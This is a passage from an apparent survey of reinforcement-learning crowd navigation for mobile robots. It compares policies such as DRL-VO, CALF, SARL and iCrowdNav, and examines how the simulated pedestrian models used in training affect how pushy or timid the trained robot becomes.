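Long and colleagues compared their policy with NH-ORCA, a version of ORCA for wheeled robots that can't move sideways. They ran a circle crossing with evenly spaced robots 50 times for each group size. The success rate is the share of robots that arrived, not the share of runs without a failure.

| Robots | NH-ORCA success, % | Learned policy success, % | NH-ORCA extra time, s | Learned policy extra time, s |
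|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 92.5 | 100 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 90.0 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 15 | 80.7 | 100 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 78.0 | 96.5 | 1.80 | 0.51 |

NH-ORCA had the easier input, since the simulator gave it every robot's exact position and velocity, but the learned policy had trained on circle crossings. A network of the same design trained to imitate about 800,000 recorded samples succeeded only 60% to 72% of the time, so reinforcement learning seems to matter more than the network's design.

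In another test, two groups swapped places through a narrow corridor with obstacles. Only the policy from the second training stage succeeded. NH-ORCA works with a list of agents, so it needed a separate map and route planner to deal with the walls, and it failed.

*Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018) kept the first paper's network, reward and training stages, and added a controller that switches to simpler rules in very easy and very dangerous situations. When it repeated the circle tests with ten robots, the learned policy's extra time without the controller was 0.63 s, up from 0.21 s in the first paper, while NH-ORCA's was 0.88 s in both. The learned policy was faster both times, but its lead shrank from 0.67 s to 0.25 s, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

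The learned policy on its own could take a curved path across an open floor, or wander around its goal instead of driving to it. It also performed badly on robots unlike those in training. When Fan and colleagues raised the top speed from 1 m/s to 3 m/s, about 20% of robots got stuck, and collisions rose when they made the robots larger. Unlike CADRL, this network doesn't take the robot's radius and preferred speed as inputs, so it can't adjust for a wider or faster robot.

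### The other robots were the pedestrians

Fan and colleagues point out that their training used no pedestrian data. It still had a pedestrian model, because the other robots stood in for people. Each moving obstacle was a disc of 0.12 m radius that never moved sideways or backwards and never exceeded 1 m/s, which is slower than the average desired walking speed in Helbing and Molnár's model. It also ran the same policy as the robot, so training assumed reciprocity, as in CADRL's self-play.

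Long and colleagues did test their policy against robots that don't cooperate. Six robots running the policy avoided two rectangular robots that drove straight ahead at a fixed high speed. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one scene, and a robot moving in a straight line at constant speed is about the easiest kind of uncooperative neighbour to avoid.

### Adding tracked people to the scans

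Xie and Dames (2023) argue in *DRL-VO* that policies given only raw scans can't tell people from static obstacles, and they use a tracker as well as the scanner. Their network takes three 80 × 80 grids. One holds half a second of scans, recorded as the nearest and average distance in each of 80 sectors. The other two hold the velocities of people that a camera and tracker have found in the 20 × 20 m area ahead, each stored in the cell where the person is. The policy also receives a point 2 m ahead on a planned route.

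The second addition is a reward for heading in a safe direction. At each step, the training procedure samples possible headings at the robot's current speed. It discards any that would lead to a collision if everyone kept their velocity, and picks the remaining one closest to the route. The robot earns

0.6 · (π/6 − |θ|)

where θ is the angle between its present heading and the chosen one. This is positive when the robot is within 30° of the safe heading and negative otherwise.

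Xie and Dames trained the policy in a 3D copy of a university lobby with 34 pedestrians, who moved according to the social force model plus an extra force pushing them away from the robot. They tested it in the lobby with 5 to 55 people, and in four other buildings or halls. The table compares the policy with the same network trained without the heading reward, and with A1-RD, an earlier learned policy that uses scans alone. Each figure is the share of 100 drives without a collision.

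| Test | DRL-VO, % | Without heading reward, % | A1-RD, scans only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, 25 people | 92 | 81 | 90 |
| Lobby, 55 people | 79 | 60 | 67 |
| Autolab building, 35 people | 84 | 59 | did not reach its goals |
| Cumberland building, 35 people | 78 | 56 | 88 |
| Open square, 35 people | 87 | 86 | 96 |

Adding tracked people to the input wasn't enough to beat a policy that uses only laser scans. DRL-VO without its heading reward still had tracked people as input, but it collided more often than the scan-only A1-RD in every test that A1-RD finished. The heading reward accounts for most of DRL-VO's success. A1-RD's safety came with longer trips, because it tends to stop and wait. In the lobby with 55 people, its average trip took 26.9 s, compared with 11.8 s for DRL-VO. Xie and Dames ran A1-RD as published, without retraining it for their robot and lobby.

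None of the methods tested combined the heading reward with scans alone, so it is unclear whether the robot needs the tracker after training. Calculating the reward requires people's positions, but only during training, when the simulator supplies them. Scans alone do seem to be enough for static obstacles. With its pedestrian grids set to zero, DRL-VO placed first of 11 entries in the simulation stage of a 2022 contest in driving through dense obstacles.

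### Training on legs instead of discs

*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* applies this idea in a policy called CALF, whose only sensor input is laser scans. The reward uses the simulator's knowledge of where people are. The paper also examines how a person appears to a scanner. Most mobile robots carry their scanner 10 to 20 cm above the floor, where the beam hits two shins and misses the shoes below, which stick out 20 to 30 cm. Other simulators model each person as a single disc.

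The researchers built a simulator, LegNav, in which each person has two legs and two shoes. One foot stays planted while the other swings forward, and people step faster as they walk faster. The simulated laser hits only the legs, but the robot touching a shoe counts as a collision. The scan has 216 rays over the full circle. Four metres away, neighbouring rays are 12 cm apart, so a leg 16 cm wide returns one or two points. Beyond about 5.5 m, the leg can fall between two rays.

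CALF uses the same convolutional layers to condense each of the last three scans into 64 numbers. An attention step then weighs the three scans against one another, whereas SARL uses attention to weigh people. CALF also takes the robot's top speed as an input and varies it from 0.2 to 2 m/s in training, which addresses the weakness Fan and colleagues found. Training with PPO took 41 minutes on one graphics card, among simulated people who didn't react to the robot.

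The reward for yielding applies when someone is within 1.5 m of the robot, in the 90° sector ahead. The robot then earns a little for standing nearly still and loses reward for moving, and both amounts grow as the person gets closer. It loses 50 for driving into a person in that zone, but only 3.5 if someone walks into it while it is stationary. A comfort penalty also starts 0.5 m from the person's centre. Because the simulated body has a radius of 0.4 m, the comfort zone extends at most 0.1 m beyond the body, half the usual comfort distance.

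The table gives results in six layouts not used in training, with people who did react. Collisions include only cases where the robot hit an obstacle or drove into someone ahead of it. Yielding is the share of time the robot stood nearly still while someone was in the zone. TAGD is an earlier scan-based policy, and DWA is a classical planner that samples velocities and scores them with a fixed formula.

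| Method | Success, % | Collisions, % | Timeouts, % | Yielding, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALF, trained on legs | 95.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 32.4 |
| CALF, trained on discs | 73.1 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Plain network, same training | 64.5 | 32.5 | 0.5 | 24.7 |
| TAGD | 88.2 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 63.0 |
| DWA | 77.7 | 0.9 | 20.1 | 64.5 |

The large gap between the first two rows comes only from how the simulated people appeared to the scanner. This is good evidence that a policy has to train on the kind of scan it will be used on later. It doesn't show that LegNav's legs look like real ones, because the test people walked with the same gait model as the training people. The yielding column also needs careful reading because a robot that freezes near people scores well on it, which probably explains part of DWA's 64.5%.

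### Cameras and body poses

A camera can capture which way someone's shoulders are turned, which a laser at ankle height can't. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents iCrowdNav, a camera-based policy built on the argument that people often turn their heads and shoulders before they change direction.

Two depth cameras give the robot a view of about 140°. One part of the network projects images from several moments onto an overhead map of the floor that includes both people and obstacles. The other part starts by detecting 17 joints on each person. An attention network weighs the joints against one another to describe how the person is moving, and a second one weighs the people against the robot's state. The image-processing layers, already trained on other data, stay fixed while PPO trains the rest of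 the network.

Training took place in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's 3D simulator, among animated pedestrians who walked to random destinations according to the social force model. The table gives the share of runs without a collision in the denser of two test crowds, which had 0.2 people per square metre. Each figure comes from 75 runs.

| Method | Office lobby, 7 m wide, % | Hospital corridor, 4 m, % | Warehouse, 2.5 m, % |
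|---|---|---|---|
| iCrowdNav | 91 | 84 | 80 |
| Without body poses | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Simple obstacle map in place of the floor map | 83 | 77 | 73 |
| DRL-VO | 83 | 72 | 71 |
| DWA | 75 | 75 | 72 |

Body poses added four to six points, which is three or four runs out of 75 and could be chance in any one place. But the full policy was also ahead in all three places with the sparser crowd, so the benefit is probably real. It is less clear that the benefit comes from reading intentions. The social force model decides where a simulated pedestrian goes, and the animation presumably follows. If so, simulated pedestrians don't turn their shoulders before changing course, and the policy can't have learned that cue from them. The poses may instead help it work out which way someone is already walking.

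### What the policy gains and loses without a tracker

A policy that works straight from laser scans doesn't use a tracker, so missed tracks can't cause it to fail. Xie and Dames list missed tracks, which happen when people block one another from view, among the causes of DRL-VO's failures. Most simulated comparisons leave this problem out. *Don't Risk It!* (2026), which trains another scan-only policy, gives DRL-VO privileged information about people's movements in its tests, just as Long and colleagues gave NH-ORCA exact positions. A scan-only policy that matches its competitor in such a test would probably do better than it on a real robot.

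Policies that use laser scans also need no special treatment for walls and furniture. Agent-level policies often have no input for them, so *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* needed a separate test for such policies, with no walls, where every obstacle is a person standing still.

The drawback is that social rules apply to people and not to walls, and a raw laser scan doesn't label which is which. Long and colleagues could have added a penalty for coming close to any surface, but it would make the robot keep as far from door frames as from people. Bao and colleagues used such a penalty. Their robot loses reward whenever its centre is within 0.9 m of a person or an obstacle, so it is penalised in any doorway narrower than 1.8 m. Their policy can tell people from obstacles, but its reward doesn't use that distinction.

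CALF does the reverse, which seems the more promising approach. The rewards used by Long and colleagues, Xie and Dames, CALF and iCrowdNav don't set a passing side. CALF's method could teach one, since a simulator could check SA-CADRL's zones against people's true positions while the policy receives only scans.

But a policy can only follow a rule about people if it can pick them out. Moving legs have a recognisable rhythm. Someone standing still returns two small, motionless clusters of points, much like two table legs, and three scans covering 0.3 s contain little to tell them apart. *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation* (2026) describes the related difficulty that scan points have no goals or policies of their own and some belong to static obstacles. Its method builds shapes around the visible edges of groups, with a margin based on the distances people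 keep from one another. The robot can then respect a group's space without tracking individuals or single points, or knowing how many people are in the group.

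## What does a robot learn when simulated people always yield or never notice it?

A policy can locate people from tracked positions and laser scans, but it learns how they respond to a robot only from the simulator. In most simulators, people either always do their share to avoid a collision or never react to the robot. Real people are less consistent, since some step aside early and others are looking at a phone and may not notice the robot.

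Both settings can teach the robot something false. Consider again a robot 4 seconds from its goal, which can either go straight past a person or take a detour that adds one second. If every simulated person yields, going straight never ends in a collision during training. It is worth 0.656 against 0.590 for the detour, so the robot learns to go straight. Now suppose that 20% of real people don't yield, and that the robot hits each of them. Going straight is then worth

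0.8 · 0.656 − 0.2 · 0.25 = 0.475

which is well below the detour's 0.590. The detour becomes the better choice once about 7% of people don't yield, but the robot can't know that it has passed this point, because pushing ahead never went wrong in training.

If simulated people never react, staying on a collision course always ends badly, so the robot learns to detour every time. Among people who would all have stepped aside, the detours lose it about 0.07 per encounter. A robot that always keeps going straight loses more, about 0.12, when 20% of people don't yield. So if there is room to go round, too much caution loses less than too little.

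That changes when there is no short way round. If the alternative to going straight is to wait ten seconds for the crowd to clear, waiting is worth 0.9¹⁴, or 0.229. Under the standard reward, going straight would be better even if almost half of the people failed to yield, partly because the collision penalty is so weak. A robot that trained among people who never react would wait anyway. These results are calculated from the reward, not measured.

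In a simulator that hides the robot from the simulated people, the robot also learns that nothing it does, including coming close, changes anyone's path. Moves that work by influencing people, such as edging forward to signal that it is going through, therefore gain it nothing. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot 0.6 m wide in a corridor 1.5 m wide, leaving about 0.3 m free. Real people would usually go into single file, but the simulated ones keep coming side by side, so the robot can avoid a collision only by backing out of the corridor.

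### CADRL's penalty for making the other agent late

Agents trained with CADRL, the first of these learned policies, often drove straight at their goals and relied on the other agent to yield, until Chen and colleagues added a penalty for making the other agent late. They don't say how often the agents did this.

CADRL was trained by self-play, so both agents ran the same network. An agent can still push ahead of the other, because the two are rarely in identical positions. If the network learns to give way when the other agent is slightly ahead, then the agent that is slightly ahead can safely learn to go first. The two agents then avoid colliding, but one does all the waiting. ORCA's demonstrations contained the same pattern, including one in which an agent forced the other off course into a wide arc.

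The penalty subtracts 0.1 from the value an agent learns from when its own extra time is under 1.0 second and the other agent's is over 2.0 seconds.

Suppose two agents each start 4 m from their goals and prefer to travel at 1 m/s. One arrives after 4.3 seconds and the other after 6.4. Their delays of 0.3 and 2.4 seconds meet both conditions, so the fast agent's value falls from 0.636 to 0.536. Arriving about 1.6 seconds later would lower its value by the same amount, so the fast agent has a strong reason to give way.

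Because the thresholds are sharp, though, an agent can make the other agent 1.9 seconds late without being penalised. It could also gain by dawdling until its own extra time reached 1.0 second to avoid the penalty, since arriving after 5 seconds is worth 0.590 and the penalised trip only 0.536. A trained agent may never learn to do this, but a penalty that grew smoothly with the other agent's delay would rule it out.

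The penalty also depends on the other agent reacting. If simulated people ignore the robot, it can't make them late, and it learns nothing from comparing arrival times. The reward that trained SARL has no such penalty, although the simulator could have measured the delays.

Chen and colleagues tested CADRL once against an uncooperative agent that drove straight from right to left. The CADRL agent avoided it by veering further to its left than it did with a cooperative partner. The test was easy because an agent that keeps its velocity does exactly what CADRL's one-second forecast assumes.

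### The same robot in two crowds

The 2018 tests of SARL show how much simulated people's behaviour can matter. Chen and colleagues ran each method through 500 circle crossings in which people ignored the robot and 500 in which people reacted to it.

| Robot's method | Success, people ignore it, % | Success, people react, % | Mean time, people ignore it, s | Mean time, people react, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
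| ORCA | 43 | 99 | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| CADRL | 78 | 94 | 10.80 | 10.82 |
| LSTM policy | 95 | 98 | 11.82 | 11.29 |
| SARL | 100 | 99 | 10.55 | 10.58 |
| LM-SARL | 100 | 100 | 10.46 | 10.59 |

ORCA is by far the worst method when simulated people ignore the robot, with a 43% success rate, but when they react it succeeds 99% of the time, more often than CADRL. Neither figure is an estimate of how an ORCA robot would do among real people, who don't all ignore the robot or all move according to ORCA.

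Two other differences between the tests affect the comparison. When people could see the robot, Chen and colleagues gave the ORCA robot an extra 0.1 m of virtual radius, which helps explain its slower trips. They also penalised the learned policies for coming within 0.2 m of people, but only when people could see the robot. SARL took almost the same time in both crowds and, when people reacted, spent 2% of its time within 0.2 m of them, compared with 10% for CADRL, so there is little sign that SARL took advantage of them.

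### Robots that barely avoid anyone

If simulated people do most of the avoiding, even a very simple robot should do well. Mavrogiannis and colleagues tested this in their 2021 survey with two crude robots. One drove straight towards its goal and stopped whenever a person was less than 0.2 m away. The other had no sensor input. They compared these robots with ORCA and with learned policies including CADRL and SARL, in circle crossings with 5 to 49 people and 100 random cases for each crowd size.

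One crude robot drove straight and stopped near people, and another was blind to them. When ORCA steered the people, both reached their goals faster on average than a robot steered by ORCA, whatever the size of the crowd. The learned policies also struggled to beat the robot that stopped. When the social force model steered the people, the robot that stopped failed to reach its goal once the crowd was denser than 0.2 people per square metre, and the blind robot collided in more than 70% of cases.

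The densities are uncertain. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a circle of 3 m radius, or about 28 m², but the densities they quote for 7 and 28 people correspond to an area about five times as large. Forty-nine people with a radius of 0.3 m also wouldn't fit around the edge of a 3 m circle. This doesn't affect the comparison between robots, which all faced the same crowds, but the threshold of 0.2 people per square metre may not be exact.

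The crude robots did so well partly because of how ORCA divides the work of avoiding a collision. A simulated person makes half of the remaining change in velocity at every step, so with enough time they can do most of the avoiding alone. Mavrogiannis and colleagues add that ORCA picks the best velocity for the next moment without considering the shortest overall path, which a robot driving straight at its goal follows by default.

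The results among ORCA people are average travel times, so they don't show that the blind robot was safe. An ORCA robot that had to do all the avoiding among five people collided in 57% of runs, and ORCA people avoiding a blind robot probably fail quite often too. Still, the speed result shows that a good score among ORCA people may reflect their behaviour more than the robot's. Mavrogiannis and colleagues conclude that testing only in such a crowd is not necessarily informative. Comparing a learned policy with a crude robot in the same test would show how much of the policy's score comes from the crowd.

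In *From Crowd Simulation to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Fraichard and Levesy (2020) tested whether three methods for animating simulated crowds could steer a real robot. Such methods assume that everyone follows the same rule and knows the position and movement of everyone nearby. When Fraichard and Levesy relaxed these assumptions, all three methods had safety problems that would cause collisions in the real world. ORCA's drop from 99% to 43% is consistent with this finding.

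### Why researchers hide the robot

After CADRL, the most common way to discourage pushy behavior was to train the robot in simulations where pushing gained it nothing. Liu and colleagues made the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians when they trained DS-RNN in 2020, because it could otherwise earn a high reward with an extremely aggressive policy.

DS-RNN's reward makes this worry reasonable. It gives 10 for reaching the goal and 2 for each metre of progress, and it subtracts 20 for a collision. A comfort penalty starts when the gap to the nearest person falls below 0.25 m. If people always step clear in time, a robot that drives through the middle of the crowd collects the full reward for progress and almost no penalties. The reward doesn't include the time other people lose. Hiding the robot from the simulated people makes up for this omission, and it is easier than adding the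 missing term, which would need a weight and a definition of delay.

*A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, from December 2025, hides the robot from simulated crowds of 5 and 20 people so that it doesn't learn to force them to yield. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, from August 2026, hides the robot for the same reason, but notes as a limitation that such a crowd doesn't fully capture how people and robots interact. The laser-scan policy CALF was also trained with the robot hidden, so that it would learn to dodge people instead of relying on them to step aside.

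Some researchers also defend the invisible setting as a fair test. *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulator, replays recorded paths of real pedestrians in 33 scenarios, so the people can't react to the robot. The paper acknowledges this limitation but argues that the setting fits the default goal of social navigation, which is to leave people's intended movement unchanged. *HiCrowd* (2026), a method in which a learned policy picks a point for the robot to follow through the crowd, also replays recorded paths in one of its tests. It adds the practical reason that people may overlook a small robot and react too late.

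The second argument is stronger. Some people nearby won't see a knee-high robot, and it should be able to cope with them. But requiring a robot to leave everyone's path unchanged is stricter than the standard people apply to one another. When two people meet in a corridor, both usually shift a little, and neither thinks the other rude. Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that people often expect cooperation when they walk, and that a robot confuses them when it doesn't behave as they expect. A robot that tries to do all the avoiding may swerve or stop just as the other person steps aside for it.

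### The robots that left the arena

If nobody makes room for a robot, it has a strong incentive to avoid the crowd altogether. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 simulator, a robot could leave the 12 m square where the crowd walked and still count as successful.

In August 2026, *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* put walls around the square and counted leaving it as a collision. The robot had left the square in 16.1% of the earlier successes for the 2022 policy with the constant-velocity forecast, 18.7% for the paper's own diffusion policy when it planned one move at a time, and 19.8% when it planned five.

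The table compares the original success rates with two corrections. The middle column is calculated from the published shares by counting every run that left the square as a failure. The last column gives the results measured after retraining with walls.

| Policy | Original success, % | Original success minus runs that left, % | Success after retraining with walls, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 policy, constant-velocity forecast | 87.0 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
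| Diffusion policy, one move | 86.2 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Diffusion policy, five moves | 90.6 | 72.7 | 84.7 |

When runs that left the square are counted as failures, the three policies have nearly the same success rate. Retraining with walls barely helped the two policies that choose one move at a time, but it raised the five-move policy's success rate 12 points above its recounted rate. The five-move policy led the 2022 policy by only 3.6 points in the original test and by about 10 with walls, so most of the difference between them did not show up in the original test.

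The learned policies probably left the square partly because they had discovered a shortcut, since nothing in the original setup discouraged leaving. But leaving is also at least partly a result of the invisible setting, because the ORCA robot, which doesn't learn, left the square in 31.8% of its successful runs, a larger share than any learned policy. An ORCA robot shifts away from whoever is near, and if nobody makes room in return, the crowd can push it outwards step by step. With walls, the ORCA robot succeeded in only 47.0% of runs.

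The simulated people ignored the robot and were also hard to predict, because each had a 50% chance of picking a new goal every second. Walls make such a crowd harder to navigate, since a robot near a wall has fewer ways to escape from someone who suddenly turns towards it. Some of the failures with walls may have been unavoidable, so 74.5% isn't a clean measure of how well the 2022 policy navigates crowds.

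### Does hiding the robot make it timid?

A timid robot stops, waits or takes a long way round when people would have made room for it. There are good reasons to expect this from a robot trained among people who never react, and the corridor example gives one. Collisions that the robot can't prevent could also make it timid. If people sometimes walk into it whatever it does, the value network learns to assign a low value to simply being near people, and the robot learns to keep away from them.

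*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* deals with this problem in CALF by using two collision penalties, 50 and 3.5. The larger one applies only if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is in the zone ahead where the robot is meant to yield. The smaller one covers every other contact with a person, because the robot may have had no chance to yield. This removes most of the penalty for being in someone's way. However, a robot that cuts across someone's path at full speed and gets hit in the side also receives a penalty of only 3.5, less than the 9 for running out of time.

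CALF provides some of the best evidence on timidity because it trained the robot among people who ignored it and tested it among people who reacted. None of the five policies trained this way, which included versions with a plain network and with disc-shaped simulated people, ran out of time in more than 1.6% of test runs. They tended to make the opposite mistake and collide. Even with the full CALF network and leg-shaped people, two of the three learning algorithms produced policies that hit an obstacle or drove into someone in 10.1% and 14.6% of runs.

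Hiding the robot from simulated pedestrians during training doesn't always make it timid or careful. CALF's reward also affects how readily the robot waits. It rewarded the robot for stopping when someone was close ahead and removed the reward for speed while they were there, but it also gave a small penalty at every step and a larger one for running out of time. The researchers didn't train a matching policy among people who reacted to the robot, so their tests can't show what hiding it changed.

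Van Der Meer and colleagues trained and tested in the same two settings, but their results suggest the opposite, because every failure was a timeout. A timid robot could time out, but so could one that gets stuck or drives slowly.

The survey by Mavrogiannis and colleagues complicates the other half of the argument, that yielding people make a robot pushy. They trained the same kinds of policy either among ORCA people, who always do their share of the avoiding, or among people steered by the social force model. The policies trained among ORCA people were more conservative, while those trained with the social force model moved faster and collided more. This isn't a clean test, because the demonstrations that started off the training changed along with the crowd. A policy that began by copying a cautious ORCA robot may have stayed cautious.

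Timidity should matter most in dense crowds, where there may be no way through unless someone moves. The usual tests are not very dense. Twenty people in a 12 m square make 0.14 people per square metre, whereas Mavrogiannis and colleagues give average densities between 0.31 and 0.40 for five widely used recordings of real pedestrians. At those densities, a robot that expects nobody to make way will find far fewer gaps, and it could do much worse than it does in the standard tests.

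### Making only some people yield

Researchers can randomly make some simulated people yield and others not. This could teach the robot to check whether a person is yielding, which it can't learn if everyone yields or no one does.

Suppose the robot in the first example can also slow down for half a second to see whether the person is giving way, then go straight if they are and take the detour if not. The delay multiplies the value of either route by 0.949. The table gives the value of each choice in three crowds.

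| Robot's choice | Everyone yields | 20% don't yield | Nobody yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.656 | 0.475 | −0.250 |
| Take the detour | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Slow down, look, then choose | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.560 |

Checking is the best choice only in the mixed crowd, because in the other two there is nothing to find out. In this example, it is the best choice when between about 4% and 51% of people don't yield. A robot trained only among people of one kind has no reason to learn to check, however long it trains.

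The calculation assumes that the person gives some visible sign of whether they will yield within half a second, and that the policy can detect it from the person's velocity or from memory. If the policy can't tell the two kinds of people apart, it learns one response to both, which depends on the proportion of each. Going straight is worth 0.611 when 5% of people don't yield, which is better than the detour, but only 0.565 when 10% don't, which is worse. A designer who adds a few inattentive people to a cooperative crowd may therefore end up with a robot that is just as pushy as before.

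Two groups discussed earlier trained their policies in mixed crowds. Everett and colleagues trained GA3C-CADRL with some agents that ran the same policy, some that stood still and some that didn't cooperate. Maddumage and colleagues used ORCA pedestrians who didn't always perceive the robot. Neither study shows what effect the mixture had. Maddumage and colleagues, for example, compared two rewards in the same mixed crowd, so the mixture can't explain the difference between the two rewards' results.

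Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest making the mixture more realistic by varying people's attention and flexibility. They argue that an inattentive person shouldn't be completely blind to the robot, because someone looking at a phone may still notice it in the corner of their eye. Flexibility is how far people are willing to depart from their preferred path. A person in a hurry might see the robot and still not move over. The robot needs to respond differently to these two people, because slowing down in plain view can get the attention of the person with the phone but won't make the person in a hurry change course.

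Self-play is another way to avoid both extremes, because each agent has its own goal and gives way about as often as the robot does. But Chen and colleagues saw CADRL's agents become pushy in self-play. Agents that train together can also settle on habits that work only among themselves, such as passing on a particular side. Long and colleagues used self-play with up to 58 robots, but tested the trained policy against uncooperative neighbours in only one scene.

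In adversarial training, a second learned policy controls some of the simulated people and earns reward when the robot fails. This should expose weaknesses that random encounters rarely reveal, such as how the robot handles a person who speeds up just as it commits to a gap. But it also prepares the robot for people who try to get in its way, which very few real people do. Under the standard reward, the robot's best response to such a person is to keep well away, so adversarial pedestrians would probably make it both safer and more timid unless they were only a small part of the crowd.

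Testing can cover both extremes even if training doesn't. *HiCrowd* tested every planner in two versions of the same scenes. In one, people replayed their recorded paths and ignored the robot. In the other, people had the same starting points and goals, but ORCA steered them at up to 1.75 m/s and they reacted to the robot. A pushy robot should do much worse in the replayed version, where nobody moves out of its way. A timid robot is harder to detect, because it can succeed in both versions while taking longer than it needs to among people who would have let it through. Detecting it would require comparing its travel time in the reacting crowd with that of a bolder robot, or of one that drives straight and stops.

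## Do more realistic simulated pedestrians produce better robots?

Simulated pedestrians react to the robot only if it is visible to them. How they walk and make room depends on the pedestrian model. ORCA remains a common choice, although real people don't always share the work of avoiding each other equally. Robots would plausibly learn better among more lifelike pedestrians, and in the most direct comparison, robots trained among ORCA pedestrians did keep less distance from people than robots trained among social-force pedestrians. However, the tests also used only simulated pedestrians.

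### Three pedestrian models compared

Van Der Meer and colleagues trained CADRL, SARL and an LSTM policy among pedestrians steered by ORCA, by the social force model and by the headed social force model. In the plain social force model, a pedestrian has no front and slides sideways as easily as it walks ahead. The headed version gives each pedestrian a heading θ and splits the forces into

forward force = (pull + pushes) along the heading

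sideways force = k₁ · (pushes across the heading) − k₂ · sideways speed

turning torque = −k₃ · (θ − θ*) − k₄ · turning speed

The k's are constants. The k₂ term damps sideways movement, and the torque turns the pedestrian towards a desired heading θ*. In the original version, θ* points along the pull towards the goal. Van Der Meer and colleagues made it point along the sum of the pull and the pushes. If someone on the left pushes half as hard as the goal pulls, a pedestrian setting off from rest now turns about 27° to the right instead of continuing to face the goal. In an example with five people crossing a circle, pedestrians in the original version nearly collided in the middle, while those in the modified version kept apart.

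One training scenario was a circle crossing with a radius of 7 m. In the second, parallel traffic, the robot drove 12 m against a stream of people in a strip 14 m long and 3 m wide. The third, hybrid, picked one of these two at random for each episode. Three policies, three pedestrian models and three scenarios gave 27 trained networks. The robot was invisible in training and visible in the tests, which covered both layouts, all three pedestrian models and crowds of 5 to 25 people. Each network had 3,000 test runs, 100 for each combination of these conditions.

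SARL succeeded in nearly 100% of runs at every crowd size, while the other two policies got worse as the crowd grew. All the learned policies' failures were timeouts. The limit was 50 seconds for a trip that takes 12 to 14 seconds at full speed, so a robot that timed out had been badly delayed. Training only in parallel traffic seems to have been one cause. SARL policies trained that way kept far from people and sometimes ran out of time. Five people in the strip make a crowd almost four times as dense as five people in the circle, so the robot had learned in much tighter conditions. In the visible setting, people made way for the robot, which they had never done in training, and this probably also helped to prevent collisions.

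Training on a mix of the two layouts worked best. The SARL policies trained in this hybrid scenario had the shortest trips, moved most smoothly, and spent the most time more than 0.5 m from people. They also had the highest success rate in three layouts that none of the policies had trained in: a stream of people crossing the robot's path, a square of people standing still, and people wandering between random goals.

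Van Der Meer and colleagues then compared the pedestrian models, using only the SARL policies from the hybrid scenario. The pedestrian model used in testing made little difference, less than the one used in training. Training with the headed model gave the shortest and quickest trips. Training with the plain social force model gave the most time spent more than 0.5 m from people and the gentlest acceleration. The ORCA-trained policy stayed closest to people and moved most abruptly, especially in dense crowds. The differences were moderate, as average trips took roughly 17 to 19 seconds for every training model and crowd size, and average acceleration stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1 m/s².

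The test crowd had only a small effect, as one would expect for a policy that almost never fails in any crowd. It mattered much more for the crude robots that Van Der Meer and colleagues tested. Their success rates fell as crowds grew, and were lowest with the social force model and highest with ORCA. This is consistent with the 2021 survey by Mavrogiannis and colleagues, in which crude robots did well among ORCA pedestrians and badly among social-force ones.

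### Why did the ORCA-trained robot keep less distance?

The training set-ups differed in their demonstrations as well as their pedestrian models. Each network began by imitating 3,000 demonstrations in which the set-up's pedestrian model also steered the robot. The ORCA-trained policy started by copying an ORCA robot, and the other two by copying robots steered by forces that push them away from people. The reward penalised only gaps under 0.2 m, so any extra distance the robot kept from people came from the crowd or from the demonstrations, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

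Mavrogiannis and colleagues had the same problem but got the opposite result, with the ORCA crowd producing the more cautious policies. Because the two studies disagree, we can't safely say that social-force pedestrians generally make robots more considerate.

Policies trained with the headed model also received each person's heading and turning speed as inputs, which the other policies lacked. Van Der Meer and colleagues set the weights for these inputs to zero when they tested the policies in the other crowds. Part of the headed model's advantage in training could come from these inputs rather than from more realistic walking.

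Each combination also had only one trained network. When Chen and colleagues trained the same policy five times in 2019, its extra time had a standard deviation of 0.24 s, so gaps of a few tenths of a second between pedestrian models could be due to chance.

Van Der Meer and colleagues also argue that policies trained with the force models generalise better. In an ORCA crowd, these policies kept more distance and accelerated more gently than in the crowds they had trained in, whereas the ORCA-trained policy accelerated harder in a force-model crowd than in an ORCA one. But the ORCA crowd was the easiest of the three for the crude robots, so any policy should do better after moving into it and worse after leaving it, however well it generalises.

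The study's most important limit is that no real people took part. The policies also received people's positions and velocities from the simulator, though SARL still succeeded in nearly all runs with 15 people when the researchers added random errors of up to 30%. The researchers recommend training in several layouts with the headed model, then testing with ORCA and the social force model. That is reasonable for simulation, but the study can't show whether it produces a better robot in a real corridor.

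### Replaying recorded crowds

The most direct way to get realistic pedestrians is to record real ones. *SocNavBench* takes its 33 scenes from two public collections of pedestrian recordings, ETH and UCY. Each scene lasts up to a minute and contains 24 to 72 people, who walk in groups, follow one another, pace and wait. The recordings already contain these behaviors, so no pedestrian model has to reproduce them.

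If the robot drives into a recorded person, the simulator registers a collision and the person keeps walking along the same path. *SocNavBench* treats the recorded paths as the ones people would prefer, so a robot that comes very close to someone has probably got in their way. This rule works for scoring a robot, but it can't show whether the person would have stepped aside.

The benchmark compared four methods, including SA-CADRL, a network its developers had already trained by self-play; ORCA, which the researchers set to do all the avoiding; and a route planner that ignored people.

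| Method | Successful scenes, of 33 | Scenes that failed by hitting a person | Mean time, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 32 | 0 | 15.9 |
| ORCA, doing all the avoiding | 24 | 8 | 22.1 |
| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 15.1 |
| Planner that ignores people | 9 | 23 | 16.1 |

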